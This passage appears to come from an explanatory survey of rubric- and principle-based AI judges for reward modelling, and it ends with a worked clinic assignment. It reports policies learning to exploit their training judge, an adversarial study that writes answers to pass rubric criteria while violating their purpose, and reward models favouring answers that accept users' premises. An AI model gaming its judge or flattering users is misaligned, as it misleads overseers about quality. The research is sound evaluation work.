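The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark, which worked slightly better than the weighted average. They used this version to compare rubrics. The table shows how the trained policies scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

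| What the judge used during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own impression, from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model can apparently write rubrics that are about as useful as human-written ones if it has a good answer to work from. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

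These gains may be partly illusory, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the trained policies in the main HealthBench comparison. Later work on rubric training found that policies learned to exploit this same judge. Gunjal and colleagues also tested the policies on multiple-choice science questions with known answers. There, the best rubric method beat direct scoring by up to 7% in relative terms, which is a more trustworthy result than the relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench.

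### Drawing principles from human comments

A developer can also extract principles from the reasons people give. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from comments by more than 7,000 people on pairs of chatbot answers. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgements, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the passage that supported each one. Three volunteers checked 126 of these judgements, and their majority view agreed with the model on 88.9%.

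The commentators rarely gave the same reasons. The researchers kept a principle only if all three people who commented on an answer raised it in similar words, which left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles. This filter must have discarded some reasons that people shared but worded differently. Even so, a developer who asks one expert to write a rubric is probably getting that expert's personal selection of what matters.

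The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. On JudgeBench, the set of items with objectively correct answers, it was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. Most of that advantage depended on choosing a suitable principle for each category of question. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" for every category, the model was right 70.9% of the time.

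This kind of reward model suits questions where people want different things, because the user can choose the principle. The same model can serve one user who asks for brevity and another who asks for completeness.

### Does a principle only move the problem?

A model still has to apply the principle, so the developer may have replaced one untrustworthy verdict with another. That depends on whether judges are better at answering narrow questions than at assessing overall quality.

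The graders that Mu and colleagues tested were generally accurate. The largest was right 98.3% of the time about whether an answer acknowledged the user's feelings and 96.9% of the time about forbidden content, but only 82.9% of the time on the broadest proposition, whether the answer was complete and accurate. Smaller graders did much worse. The next size down averaged 74.8%, so a rule that works with one grader may fail with a smaller one.

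Some of the high accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because nearly every example had the same correct answer. On threatening language, the smallest grader was right 2.9% of the time and the next smallest 97.6%, which suggests that the first almost always answered yes and the second almost always answered no. A grader that never found a threat would therefore probably have scored about 97%, so the largest grader's 99.6% is weak evidence of how many threats it would catch. The researchers also used these labelled answers to improve the prompts, which may have raised the scores.

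Splitting the question doesn't help every judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had two models grade student essays, either for overall quality or separately for ideas, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. They measured the models' agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the results for one essay question, with the five separate qualities averaged.

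| What the judge graded | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, with the original examples | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality, with three examples | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Five qualities, without examples | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Five qualities, with three examples and more context | 0.54 | 0.52 |

GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on the separate qualities once it had examples, while Llama agreed slightly less. The comparison is rough because the human scores for overall quality and for the separate qualities come from different datasets. Across their experiments, Huynh and colleagues found that judges agreed more with people when people agreed with one another, which suggests that narrower questions help least where people disagree.

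The choice of which text to split into claims also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether answers matched a reference text. Some answers were accurate but left out half of what the reference contained. When GPT-4.1 split the answer into claims and checked each one, it recognised only 16% of these answers as incomplete. Every claim was true, and the procedure included no check for missing content. GPT-4.1 recognised about 47% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 87% when it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer.

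Zhang built the labels so that any omission counted against an answer. On 60 cases he labelled by hand to a looser standard, splitting the answer worked better than judging it as a whole. The developer therefore has to decide whether omissions matter before choosing how to split the question.

Small errors also add up over several propositions, as they do over the claims in a long answer. And something has to select the rules that apply. In Mu and colleagues' work, automatic labels decided whether the chatbot should answer or refuse. These matched human labels on 85% of the requests labelled as safe to answer and 90% of those labelled for a brief refusal.

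The objection is therefore partly right, since a principle doesn't remove the need to trust a model. But a principle does make errors easier to find. The developer may not know why a judge's overall verdict is wrong, but if the judge wrongly reports that an answer contains an apology, anyone can see the mistake, and the developer can test and correct that one proposition.

### Poor rubrics and exploitable ones

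A judge can do worse with a rubric than without one. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small judges to choose the better of two answers. The test pairs were difficult because the worse answer was more polished. The underlying models wrote several rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 graded the rubrics. The table shows how often the judges were right on 300 pairs that had both a good rubric and a poor one.

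| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu 3 | Judge based on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With a poor rubric, the Tulu judge did clearly worse than guessing. The benefit of a good rubric is probably overstated, because GPT-5 knew which answer was correct and graded each rubric partly on how well it separated that answer from the other. Nobody can select rubrics that way for new cases. A rubric chosen at random made little difference, so developers should test the judge with and without a rubric on the same labelled cases rather than assume that adding one helps.

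Kawabata and Sugawara trained a judge to classify rubrics as helpful or misleading and ignore the misleading ones. With the Qwen model, this judge averaged 78.5% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for the judge without rubrics. This is a sensible way to treat advice about quality, but a judge shouldn't have the same freedom over safety prohibitions, because those have to hold even when the judge classifies them as unhelpful.

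Consistent verdicts don't make a rubric safe either. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics from six methods that write reusable criteria automatically. They measured how closely three AI judges agreed when using each rubric, then tried to exploit it. One model wrote answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers, and another model checked whether those scoring at least 7 out of 10 really violated that purpose.

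Judges can all interpret a criterion the same way and still miss the same attack. The methods AgentEval and Inverse CAI produced similar agreement between judges, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.58 and 0.56, but the attacks succeeded 33% of the time against AgentEval's rubrics and 52% of the time against Inverse CAI's. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement, at 0.32, and also the lowest attack success rate, at 30%.

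The attack rates are rough estimates. A model confirmed the violations, and a majority of three human reviewers agreed with only 72.7% of those it reported. A more determined attacker might also find tricks that this one missed.

Roy and colleagues then edited their own rubrics, adding conditions for when a criterion applies, statements of what not to reward, and score caps for answers with a serious fault. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between the judges hardly changed. Because so many attacks still worked, a developer who trains a policy against such a rubric needs fresh human checks, as with any other judge.

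### What rules leave out

People often recognise a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. Mu and colleagues accept that their method would be harder to apply to something like a high-quality essay. Preferences can capture such judgements because raters don't have to explain them.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much is lost when a reward model is described in words. OpenAI's method, ARGO, tries to produce such a description. One language model writes rubrics, another acts as a judge and uses them to choose between answers, and reinforcement learning favours rubrics that lead to the same choices as the reward model. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the resulting rubrics matched about 76% of its choices. The rest may include judgements that one rubric can't express, as well as noise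 and mistakes by the judge.

The same experiment gives the best argument for writing the criteria down. One rubric showed that the reward model gave high scores to concrete results such as code and lists, even with minor inaccuracies, and favoured answers that accepted the user's premise. Another reward model, which compared web pages, preferred a page with an attractive layout but broken buttons. Few developers would approve a rule that ranks layout above working buttons if they saw it written down, but a reward model can apply that rule unnoticed for months.

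People can dispute a rule in ways they can't dispute a score. A doctor can read a criterion and say it is wrong, and a patient group can ask who chose it. But correcting the criterion may not be enough. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably editing a rubric would remove an unwanted preference from a policy trained with it.

Developers can combine explicit rules with a reward model. Mu and colleagues' system calculates its total reward using rules for faults that are easy to recognise and a reward model for everything else. For essays, the rules could forbid invented quotations while a reward model trained on human preferences ranks honest essays by how well they are written. This makes sense only if the reward model agrees with people about that kind of writing, which nobody has properly tested.

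### Silent, conflicting and badly fitting rules

No list of rules covers every case. If no rule applies and the judge has no record of matching people on that kind of case, the case should go to a person or to the cautious default. The developer should also record it, because several similar cases are a reason to write a new rule. The judge needs a verdict that means "no rule applies", since a judge that can only answer yes or no will apply the nearest rule even when it doesn't fit.

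Rules can also conflict, for example when one requires a full explanation and another sets a limit of 100 words. The developer should decide in advance which rules take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, so a developer's instruction normally overrides a user's. Within one rubric, prohibitions can take priority over requirements, and requirements over style. If two prohibitions conflict, a person should decide.

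Specifying when each rule applies removes some apparent conflicts. In Mu and colleagues' policy, an answer to someone considering self-harm must encourage them to seek professional help, but an ordinary refusal should not, so a single rule for all refusals would have been wrong for one kind or the other.

A rule can also fit a case badly even though its wording applies. A ban on explaining how to kill something would block an answer to a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The judge can follow the rule but mark such cases as possible exceptions for a person to review. If reviewers overturn the rule in many of these cases, the developer should rewrite it.

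### A worked assignment

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant that answers patients' messages, summarises records for clinicians and can send documents. The clinic sorts the work into five classes and tests a judge where it can. The results in the third column are invented.

| Class | Published evidence | Clinic's own test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a reply address a question about appointments? | The best reward model in RewardBench 2 picked the on-topic answer out of four 98.4% of the time | The judge matched the majority of staff on 294 of 300 replies | Judge alone |
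| Summaries of patients' records | One judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of human evaluators | On 200 summaries, the judge matched clinicians as well as they matched one another | Judge with audits |
| Tone of replies to distressed patients | A grader was right 98.3% of the time about whether an answer acknowledged the user's feelings (Mu and colleagues) | Staff agreed on 61% of replies about overall tone, but on 93% about single rules | Judge applying rules |
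| Sending records outside the clinic | No test is large enough to rule out rare leaks | None | Fixed rule |
| Advice about treatment | In Rwanda, the average kappa was 0.22 between an AI judge and a doctor | None | Person |

The judge can work alone on appointment questions because agreement is high and, after a mistake, the patient usually only has to send a second message. A program checks the dates and times in the replies against the clinic's calendar.

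A summary that leaves out an allergy could seriously harm someone, so clinicians also check a random 50 summaries a week. The judge's prompt makes it list the allergies, medicines and diagnoses in the record and look for each one in the summary. Checking only the claims in the summary would miss omissions, as it did in Zhang's experiment.

The staff disagree about tone too often for their overall verdicts to serve as a standard, so a panel of staff and patients votes on a short list of rules. A reply must acknowledge what the patient is feeling, must not criticise them, and must say how to reach a clinician. The judge marks each reply on each rule separately. Patients choose whether they want short or detailed replies.

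Without involving a judge, a program blocks the assistant from sending a record to any address that isn't on an approved list. This will sometimes delay a legitimate transfer, which staff can then make by hand. The clinic accepts the delay because nobody can take back a record once it has reached a stranger.

A clinician approves all treatment advice before the patient sees it. A program can first compare any dose with a reference table, but a dose within the normal range may still be wrong for that patient. The clinician's corrections also serve as labels, so the clinic can later test whether a judge matches clinicians on a narrower task, such as advice about common side effects.

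When a reply belongs to more than one class, the strictest treatment among those classes applies to the whole reply. For example, a reply about an appointment that also mentions changing a dose goes to a clinician.
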